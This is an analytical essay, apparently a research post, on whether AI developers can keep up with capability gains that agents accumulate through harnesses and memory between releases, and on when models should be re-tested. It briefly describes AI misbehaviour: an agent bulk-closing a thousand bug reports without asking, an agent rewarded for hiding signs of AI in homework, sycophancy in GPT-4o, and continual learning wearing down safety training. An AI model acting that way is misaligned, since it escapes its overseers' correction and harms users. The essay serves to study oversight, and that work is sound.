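| Live-trained product (Cursor) | 10 hours | 60 days to 2 years | 1.0004 to 1.005 | 1% to 0.1% | 1.02 to 3.4 |
| Frontier line (Opus) | 155 days | 60 days to 2 years | 1.2 to 6 | 50% to 10% | 1.2 to 32 |
| Open model, never updated, two years after its data cutoff | 730 days so far | 60 days to 2 years | 2 to 4,600 | None | 2 to 4,600 |
| Genes behind culture | 27 years | 25 to 10,000 years | 1.002 to 2.1 | 1% to 0.1% | 1.2 to 1,100 |

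Measured only by growth per cycle, developers do worse than genes did for most of history. If AI capability doubles every 180 days, it multiplies by 1.8 in one Opus cycle. A culture that doubled its capabilities every thousand years would add only 2% in a generation. Genes still fell behind because each generation of selection corrects so little of the backlog. If selection corrected 1% of the backlog per generation, that culture would end up with 2.9 times the capability that selection had covered, and at 0.1% it would have 20 times. If selection could correct half the backlog per generation, the culture would stay only 4% ahead.

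For Opus, the ratio in the last column depends most on the doubling time. If each release corrects half the backlog, the ratio is 1.2 when capability doubles every two years and 8.9 when it doubles every 60 days. Releasing twice as often has a much smaller effect, cutting the ratio from 2.2 to 1.8 when capability doubles every 180 days. For the live-trained product, the ratio depends about equally on the doubling time and the correction share, and nobody has measured either. For genes, the ratio depends heavily on the period. With a correction share of 1%, it is 1.2 at the Stone Age pace and 112 at the industrial pace.

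The upper figure for the open model isn't credible, because it requires twelve doublings in a row and most improvement loops level off much sooner. If the gains stopped after three doublings, the ratio would stay at 8 for as long as the copy remained in use. If the owner added no tools, skills or notes, the model would have old weights but no backlog.

With a doubling time of 180 days, the ratio for Opus is between 2.2 and 5, which overlaps the range of 2.9 to 20 for a culture that doubles every thousand years. The developers' lag could therefore be about as large as the genetic lag of a premodern society, but it could be trivial if gains on fixed weights are slow or soon run out.

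### A designer who can look ahead

Unlike natural selection, which could not prepare people for ice cream before it existed, developers can train a model on tasks that no customer has yet given it. This should leave fewer unforeseen problems for the next release to correct.

Steven Byrnes doubts that foresight is enough. He agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach much about it, so *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. She creates human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to be good at passing on their genes. Ev gives them pain so that they avoid injury, and a liking for sweet food so that they eat it. She tests and adjusts the design in Africa until people there behave as she wants, then leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are eating ice cream, exploring video games instead of their surroundings, and taking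 drugs to change the hunger and attention she gave them. They are not spending their life savings on the chance to be a sperm donor, even though that would pass on their genes.

Ev, the fictional designer of humans, tested her design only in the world as it was then, and people later built a different one. An agent that writes its own tools could surprise a developer in the same way. Some writers think Ev should be pleased, since humans still have children and have not died out. Byrnes replies that readers can give a fictional designer any purpose they like, but that Ev would be surprised whatever her purpose was.

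But Ev was away for 100,000 years, while a developer comes back every few months. Byrnes concedes that closer supervision "really changes the mental image". Developers also give a model far more guidance than Ev gave us. A commenter on the review points out that models learn from court judgments, philosophy books and millions of anecdotes that include other people's reactions.

Byrnes also summarizes an argument by Beren Millidge that good behaviour should generalize further than skill. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one, and a model could learn that preference before it learned the biology. The developer of the bug-sorting agent's model could likewise train it to ask before any sweeping change, long before anyone wrote a script that closes a thousand reports.

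This works if the habit survives in situations that the AI has created for itself. Byrnes is pessimistic about that because an agent has a reason to change a false belief when it makes plans fail, but the agent's plans can succeed even if its aim is bad.

Byrnes's worry applies mainly to systems that generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them without limit. Loops such as Self-Harness and Skill∞ now do this on a small scale, but they rely on a program to score each attempt. Human mathematicians developed most of their subject by judging for themselves whether an idea made sense. An agent that could judge its own work in law or business strategy as reliably as a program scores code would be much closer to what he describes.

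### Reading what has accumulated

What a hunter learned about tracking animals never entered the hunter's genes, but a developer can read an agent's runs and train the next model on them. In the experiments described earlier, such training recovered nearly all of the gain from a harness on travel planning, but none of the gain on a set of web tasks.

Stored text is also easier to repair than weights. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a company can delete a harmful document from a system's store, but nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

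This result is awkward for live training, which has by far the shortest cycle in the table. The Oxford piece describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns directly from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, many of them for a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies them, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. These updates change the same weights that store its earlier safety training. Short cycles reduce the lag, but they could therefore weaken some of the training that the updates are supposed to extend.

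The same problem could affect any system that keeps learning after release (continual learning). *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* by Subramani, Arike and others, argues that safety training now has the advantage of coming last, which it would lose if the system kept learning on the job. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a keynote talk, says that many methods of aligning a model assume that it will stay the same.

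Developers also can't read what customers keep private, whereas natural selection is affected by anything in people's lives that changes how many children they have, even if nobody else knows about it. The number of children is a crude measure, and developers get more detailed information, but only about part of a system's use. Any part that training never reaches is like the backlog of an open model that nobody updates.

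Access to the notes would not fully solve the problem. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that testing a learning system after each change would be ideal but is infeasible when every user's copy changes often and in its own way. Testing before release is also limited. Suppose a note about duplicates in March led the bug-sorting agent to adopt a new rule in April, which led it to write the script in May. A tester could fill a new model's memory with invented notes, but would struggle to invent months of notes that grew out of one another like this.

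### Correcting one habit

The clearest difference between the two cases is speed. A developer who finds a bad habit in a model can train against it directly, and many customers switch to the new weights within weeks, whereas a useful gene variant usually takes hundreds of generations to become common. The difference remains large even if many customers take a year to switch.

However, a correction can have unintended effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to talk about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality. That side effect was harmless, but a reward that makes an agent less likely to interrupt its user could also make it less likely to ask before closing a thousand reports. The training signal may also be wrong, as when users liked the flattering GPT-4o.

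The old notes also remain when the company switches models, so the agent may load the same script on its first day with the new weights. The script is useful if the new model has learned when to ask, but otherwise the problem remains even though the company has replaced every copy of the model.

A better model can also add to the backlog, as when GPT-5.5 built a harness that greatly improved GPT-5.4-mini. If each release raised the accumulation rate by 20% and g stayed the same, the gap would eventually double about every four releases. Genetic evolution, also the slower process, may have sped up cultural evolution in a similar way, if Birch and Heyes are right about larger brains and longer childhoods. But a developer can anticipate this effect and test for it.

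### Pope's three conditions

Pope argued that an AI developer would have to do three strange things to repeat the human leap: build an inner learner whose goal didn't include human values, give that learner billions of times more optimization than the process outside it, and let it run without supervision. In humans, Pope's inner learner corresponds to the brain's learning process, not the person who results. The brain's rewards don't include genetic fitness, and there is no evolutionary correction when a child learns something that will reduce it.

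In an agent with lasting memory, the inner learner is the whole loop of writing notes, testing them and choosing which to keep. Companies build these loops on purpose, and many keep edits that help the agent finish more tasks, without scoring how considerately it does so. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they are paid by the hour. It also describes an experiment that rewarded an agent for doing a simulated student's homework without obvious signs of AI.

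However, the model that writes the edits was already trained to be honest and cautious, so it may not propose a harmful rule even if the rule would raise the score. The brain's learning process contained no knowledge of genetic fitness that could have provided a similar check. These agents therefore only partly meet Pope's condition about values, and how fully they do depends on whether the loop's score outweighs the model's earlier training.

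Pope's condition about optimization is easy to meet if one only counts steps. At 50 tokens a second, an agent working around the clock writes about 250 million tokens between one Opus release and the next. Five such agents would together write more tokens than the 1.2 billion adjustments that Pope attributed to a brain in a generation.

But each release results from many small adjustments to the weights. If a developer made 100,000 of them, the ratio would fall from 1.2 billion to 12,000. Most of the agents' tokens also have no lasting effect. Pope pointed out that one well-known method of training a model to learn quickly had used 10 to 40 times as much computing in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and that later researchers got nearly the same results with almost no inner computing. This is a good reason to doubt that developers would choose a training run with so much inner computing,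 but it is less relevant to deployed agents, because customers decide how much those agents work.

The comparison therefore has to include how much the agents keep. In Skill∞, they wrote about one token for every 130 they read, a far larger share than the one in 10,000 that Pope assumed for human learning, though only part of that writing went into the final version of a skill. In StarHarness, however, only 21 edits produced a large gain on three benchmarks, so the amount of text kept is a poor measure of its value.

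The quality of what they keep is harder to judge. In the discussion of *You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes argues that notes would not help a model much with a truly new subject. He imagines training a model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, then giving the model the best textbooks. A person has to understand matrices before eigenvectors, and learns them over weeks, as the brain changes. The model would have to make sense of all the unfamiliar ideas again for each word it wrote, in a fixed number of steps. It would have to make sense of its own notes in the same way.

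Byrnes's opponent in the discussion thinks a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, so that later steps would start from a digested version of each idea. He adds that AI research may not need many concepts as new as linear algebra would be to such a model. *Prosaic Continual Learning* also predicts that long contexts and good memory will replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes, but it only sketches its proposed training method. Nobody in the discussion had run the linear algebra experiment. The harness results don't settle the question, because those agents were mostly learning local rules and better working habits in fields their models had already been trained on. If Byrnes is right, the backlog between releases will consist mainly of such rules and habits, which would make it much narrower than human culture, which has produced whole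 new subjects.

Supervision varies more than Pope's third condition allows for. A commenter under Mowshowitz's reply to Pope says developers can choose how many supervisory steps to take for each step an AI runs. They can do this in training, but after release the choice often belongs to a customer, who may approve nearly everything. Someone can usually stop a deployed agent, which nobody could do for evolution, but that person is often not the developer and may not be looking for the same faults.

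### Mowshowitz on speed and control

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running series of posts on AI, objected to Pope's conditions in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. He asked why the inner learner needs billions of times more optimization, when being better at the things that matter should be enough. He also thought that supervision need only be too weak to work, not absent.

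Pope replied that Mowshowitz had misread the purpose of the list. The list, he said, described what it would take to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, and he had never claimed that this was the only way an AI could go wrong. That answers the charge that he was claiming too much. But Mowshowitz is right that no particular ratio matters to the narrower question of whether a slow process can control a fast one. The release formula contains no threshold at a billion, and a gap can keep growing even at a ratio of two if the updates correct nothing.

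Mowshowitz's most direct argument about speed concerns human fertility. He says reproduction supervises culture, because a group that has no children must recruit or disappear, and that this used to keep monastic movements small. Now that culture changes faster relative to a human life, he argues, many more people live in cultures that are bad at reproducing. The table gives this some support, because the ratio for genes rises steeply as culture speeds up. But Mowshowitz has no measurements that separate the effect of faster cultural change from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. His argument also depends on the supervisor being unable to adapt. Natural selection can't be redirected toward contraception, whereas a developer who notices a growing backlog can train on it.

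He also expects AIs that do AI research to speed up progress enormously. A commenter replies that this would produce a human-style leap only if the inner learner sped up and training did not. The formula supports the commenter's point, since growth per cycle stays at 1.8 if D, d and T all halve.

But some parts of the cycle may not speed up. OpenAI's testing and staged release of GPT-5.6 took about a month. If 30 days of the Opus cycle were a fixed period of testing by people and everything else went ten times faster, the cycle would last 42.5 days and capability would double every 18 days. Capability would grow about fivefold per cycle instead of 1.8-fold. Mowshowitz's argument holds in this case, because a much faster process would have to wait for supervisors working at their old pace. A developer could shorten the tests, but it would know less about what it was releasing.

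Much of the rest of their exchange is about whether the human leap is evidence about learning systems in general. Pope thinks it isn't, because the way evolution works made the leap almost certain. Mowshowitz answers that few people would have found this obvious without knowing the result. Neither position depends on how often developers release models.

Better measurements might not settle the wider dispute either. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* suggests that both sides are arguing about slack, the room a learning process has before something corrects it. A commenter objects that Pope's side, which thinks there is little slack, would concede if there were a lot. But people on Soares's side would still worry if there were little, because they doubt that humanity could or would use the chance to correct an AI.

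### What would make the two cases more or less alike

The resemblance would grow if agents' gains stopped levelling off, especially if agents began developing new fields from their own notes. It would also grow if agents stored what they learned as numbers that people can't read, because a developer could then have every file and still not know what to correct. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises the most concern about changes that are both unreadable and unlimited in how far they can move a system from the version its developer tested.

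Shared memory would also make agents more like a human culture, because a habit could spread between them without passing through a developer. An agent whose acquired habits are all in ordinary files can copy them to another agent without access to the weights. A bad habit might therefore spread more easily as text, although people could also spot it more easily.

Developers could reduce the resemblance by getting usable records from more of their customers, so that they could train on more of the backlog. They could also train broad habits, such as asking before taking an action that is hard to undo, instead of waiting for each new tool. For systems whose weights change in use, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests adding some character training during deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on how much a system may change after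 testing before someone has to test it again.

Live training, in which a model updates itself through everyday use, could make the developers' lag more or less like the genetic one. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, noted that no lab had released a general-purpose model that does this. A large developer that trained one shared set of weights this way and tested it carefully could nearly eliminate the lag. If it instead gave every customer a separate set that changed each night, the updates would be just as fast, but nobody could test all the results.

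## When to re-test a model that has not been retrained

An agent can become more capable than it was when its model was safety-tested, even if the model's weights do not change. Before a release, the developer's testers put the model in a harness, give it dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and see how far it gets. The result describes that model in that harness. The developer's tests of the model behind the bug-sorting agent did not cover the script that closes a thousand reports, because the script did not exist yet.

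Testing each new set of weights doesn't solve this problem, because a model can stay in use for a year or more after its successor is released. AI developers have therefore also tried to tie testing to elapsed time or to the gains that build up between releases.

### From three months to six

In the first version of its safety framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It also aimed to test them for "every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, so taken literally, this trigger does not cover improvements that come from a customer writing a better harness.

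Anthropic also began with a three-month interval. Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were still improving how they drew out the models' abilities. Some of those tests also lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months so that its testers would not have to rush.

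Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment of a model once "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated". According to a footnote, these methods include better prompts and agent harnesses, so the rule covered capability gains even when the weights had not changed. But Anthropic had no good way to measure such gains and counted calendar time instead, so the test date did not depend on how much progress had been made.

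### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly available models "every 3-6 months". The information in a report can be 30 days old at publication, so it could be seven months old by the time the next report appears. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if it releases a significantly more capable model, or if it finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

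The new timing rules don't mention accumulated gains. If a customer finds a much better harness for an old public model, Anthropic can wait until its next report to address it. Each report has to include test results for every model it covers, but the policy sets no maximum age for those results.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties reassessment to new versions of a model. The company assesses a frontier model before its first release, and assesses a later version if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" that could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risks. It checks for such changes at the end of each post-training run. The framework sets no calendar interval for reassessment, and a better harness for an existing version would not trigger one. Google DeepMind relies on a safety margin and on monitoring after release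 to cover gains of that kind.

The EU's rules come closest to covering a change of harness. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask developers of the most advanced models to submit a report to the EU's AI Office explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. Developers must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think the explanation no longer holds. Such grounds include a material change in what the model can do, through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (the computing power a model uses while it works), and a material change in how people use the model or in the systems they build around it.

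The deadline for a new assessment depends on who makes the change. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the assessment before customers get the change. If a customer writes a powerful new script, the deadline is a "reasonable amount of time" after the developer learns of the script, which may never happen.

The Code also requires a developer to update its report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will arrive in less than a month, or if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. Opus releases are 57 days apart on average, and at that pace about half of all possible due dates fall within a month of the next release. Once the new model is out, the old one may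 no longer count as one of the developer's most capable, and the six-month duty would then lapse, though customers may keep improving their harnesses for the old model for another year. The developer would still have a duty to respond to material changes, but it could do so only if someone noticed them.

The Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not Meta or the large Chinese developers.

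### How long a safety margin lasts

A safety margin is the gap between a model's test score and the score at which the developer would need stronger protections. It has to cover any capability the model gains before the next test.

The margin means little if the testers use a poor harness. Samwald and colleagues ask testers to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and to give the model the tools it will have in ordinary use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this duty with what developers report doing. The methods it records include flexible limits on how much a model can write in hacking tests, and several attempts at each question in tests related to weapons. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, so part of the margin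 has to allow for that extra effort.

The rest has to cover later improvements, which are hard to predict. Epoch AI recommended such a buffer in its summary of the 2023 survey, in which techniques typically had compute-equivalent gains of 5 to 30. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for a test at every sixfold increase, so a single good technique could use up most or all of the distance between two tests. (The comparison is rough, because testers may already have been using some of these techniques.)

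The forecasting study mentioned earlier used the same survey to estimate how fast compute-equivalent gains had grown, but its two authors called the result very rough and the data insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well the techniques combine. If two techniques are each worth five times the training compute, together they could be worth 25 times as much, or still only five if both correct the same weakness. They also wanted to measure gains on dangerous tasks directly, because a technique that helps with an average task may help little with a dangerous one.

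Anthropic had a similar difficulty in practice. It admitted in 2024 that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods, and its 2025 policy asked only for informal forecasts of how much scores would rise before the next round of tests.

An invented example shows what a forecast would be used for. A model scores 20 points below a threshold, and better harnesses add 4 points a month. The margin lasts for

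(20 − any sudden gain) / 4 months

With no sudden gain, that is five months. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most kinds of test. If the test takes about a month, the developer has to start it by the end of the fourth month.

| Case | Margin left, in points | Months until the threshold | Latest start for a one-month test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gains of 4 points a month | 20 | 5 | After 4 months |
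| Outsiders' harness is 8 points better than the testers' | 12 | 3 | After 2 months |
| Gains of 8 points a month | 20 | 2.5 | After 1.5 months |
| A new harness adds 15 points just after the test | 5 | 1.25 | After about a week |

A six-month rule would be too slow in all four cases. A three-month rule would be fast enough only in the first.

The timing of a sudden gain also matters. If the 15-point harness appears two months after the test, steady gains will have already used up 8 points of the margin, and the harness will immediately push the model past the threshold. To allow for such a jump at any time, a developer that tests every six months would need a margin of 43 points: 28 for seven months of steady gains (six between tests and one for the test itself) and 15 for the jump. Testing every three months would reduce this to 31 points. Few developers could use a margin that large without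 treating many harmless models as dangerous.

Sudden jumps in score are more realistic than a steady rate of gain. In the harness experiments, much of the gain often came from a few edits, and one evolved harness added 35 points on a set of computer failures. In many of them, scores also levelled off. If the best possible harness would add only 15 points to this model's score, the 20-point margin would never run out, and the developer could wait for new weights before re-testing. Nobody can currently tell from a first test which of these situations a model is in.

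### Testing more often or watching the model in use

Frequent testing takes a lot of staff time. If a developer tests each of its ten models in use every three months, and each test takes a team 20 business days, testing for a single kind of risk would take 800 working days a year, enough to occupy more than three teams full time. Repeat tests should be quicker, since the 20 days include designing and debugging the test, but the testers still have to find or build the best current harness each time.

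A rushed test can also miss the gains it is meant to catch. Suppose a rushed team misses 8 points that a careful team would have found. At 4 points a month, that is two months of gains, or most of the three months the developer hoped to save by testing every three months instead of every six. Anthropic's longer interval was a reasonable choice if it produced better tests. A developer can also run lighter, automated tests between full assessments, as Samwald and colleagues provide for. It can trigger these tests based on "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances" (affordances here include the tools and systems a model can reach).

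Developers might do more good by spending some of the money for re-testing on monitoring. A tester has to guess how customers will equip an agent, whereas monitoring can show what they have built. It covers both old and new models and can detect a change within hours. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Google DeepMind's plan to update its safety arguments when monitoring shows that an update is needed. Samwald and colleagues suggest collecting reports from users, paying people who find faults, and watching software repositories and public forums for new patterns of use.

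Monitoring detects a capability only after somebody uses it. If the bug-sorting agent closes two hundred real bug reports, the company can reopen them. But if an agent helps someone shut down a power station, the damage will already have happened when the developer reports its model's involvement, which the Code requires within two days. Developers also see only part of what their customers do. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for frequent tests when mistakes are rare and permanent, though it works well when they are common and reversible.

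### Choosing between a calendar and a trigger

Testing on a fixed schedule is enough when a model's margin below the dangerous thresholds is large compared with what it could gain before the next results. A small model that sorts bug reports and is far below every threshold probably needs only scheduled tests. Scheduled tests also catch gains that build up slowly. Ten edits that each add 2 points would use up a 20-point margin, though no single edit would seem important enough to justify a test.

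Sudden changes need a trigger. Four deserve one:

- **A new tool.** The risk rises most when an agent that could only read something becomes able to change it, or can suddenly make a thousand changes at a time. Whoever adds the tool should test it first. For the bulk-closing script, this is the company, which could try it on a copy of its bug tracker.
- **Longer memory.** A test that begins with an empty memory is weak evidence about an agent with six months of notes. The developer should test again when it lets agents keep notes for much longer or share them with many others.
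- **A published harness.** Once somebody posts a much better harness online, anyone can use it the same day. The developer can run its existing test set with that harness first, and start a full assessment if the score rises by more than, say, a quarter of the remaining margin.
- **A jump in use.** Greater use doesn't make a model more capable, but it makes rare failures more frequent. A mistake that occurs once in a million tasks happens about every 100 days at 10,000 tasks a day, and every day at a million.

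Developers could write these triggers into their reports now. The Code already asks them to list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a model's risks would fail, and to update the report when one of those conditions occurs. "A public harness scores within 10 points of the threshold" would be a usable condition, because an outsider could check it too.

Re-testing is less useful for open-weight models. If the developer in the example had published the model's weights, it could still re-test the model in the fourth month, but it could not withdraw the copies or add protections to them. Before publication, it would need a safety margin large enough to allow for every harness that people might build while those copies remained in use.
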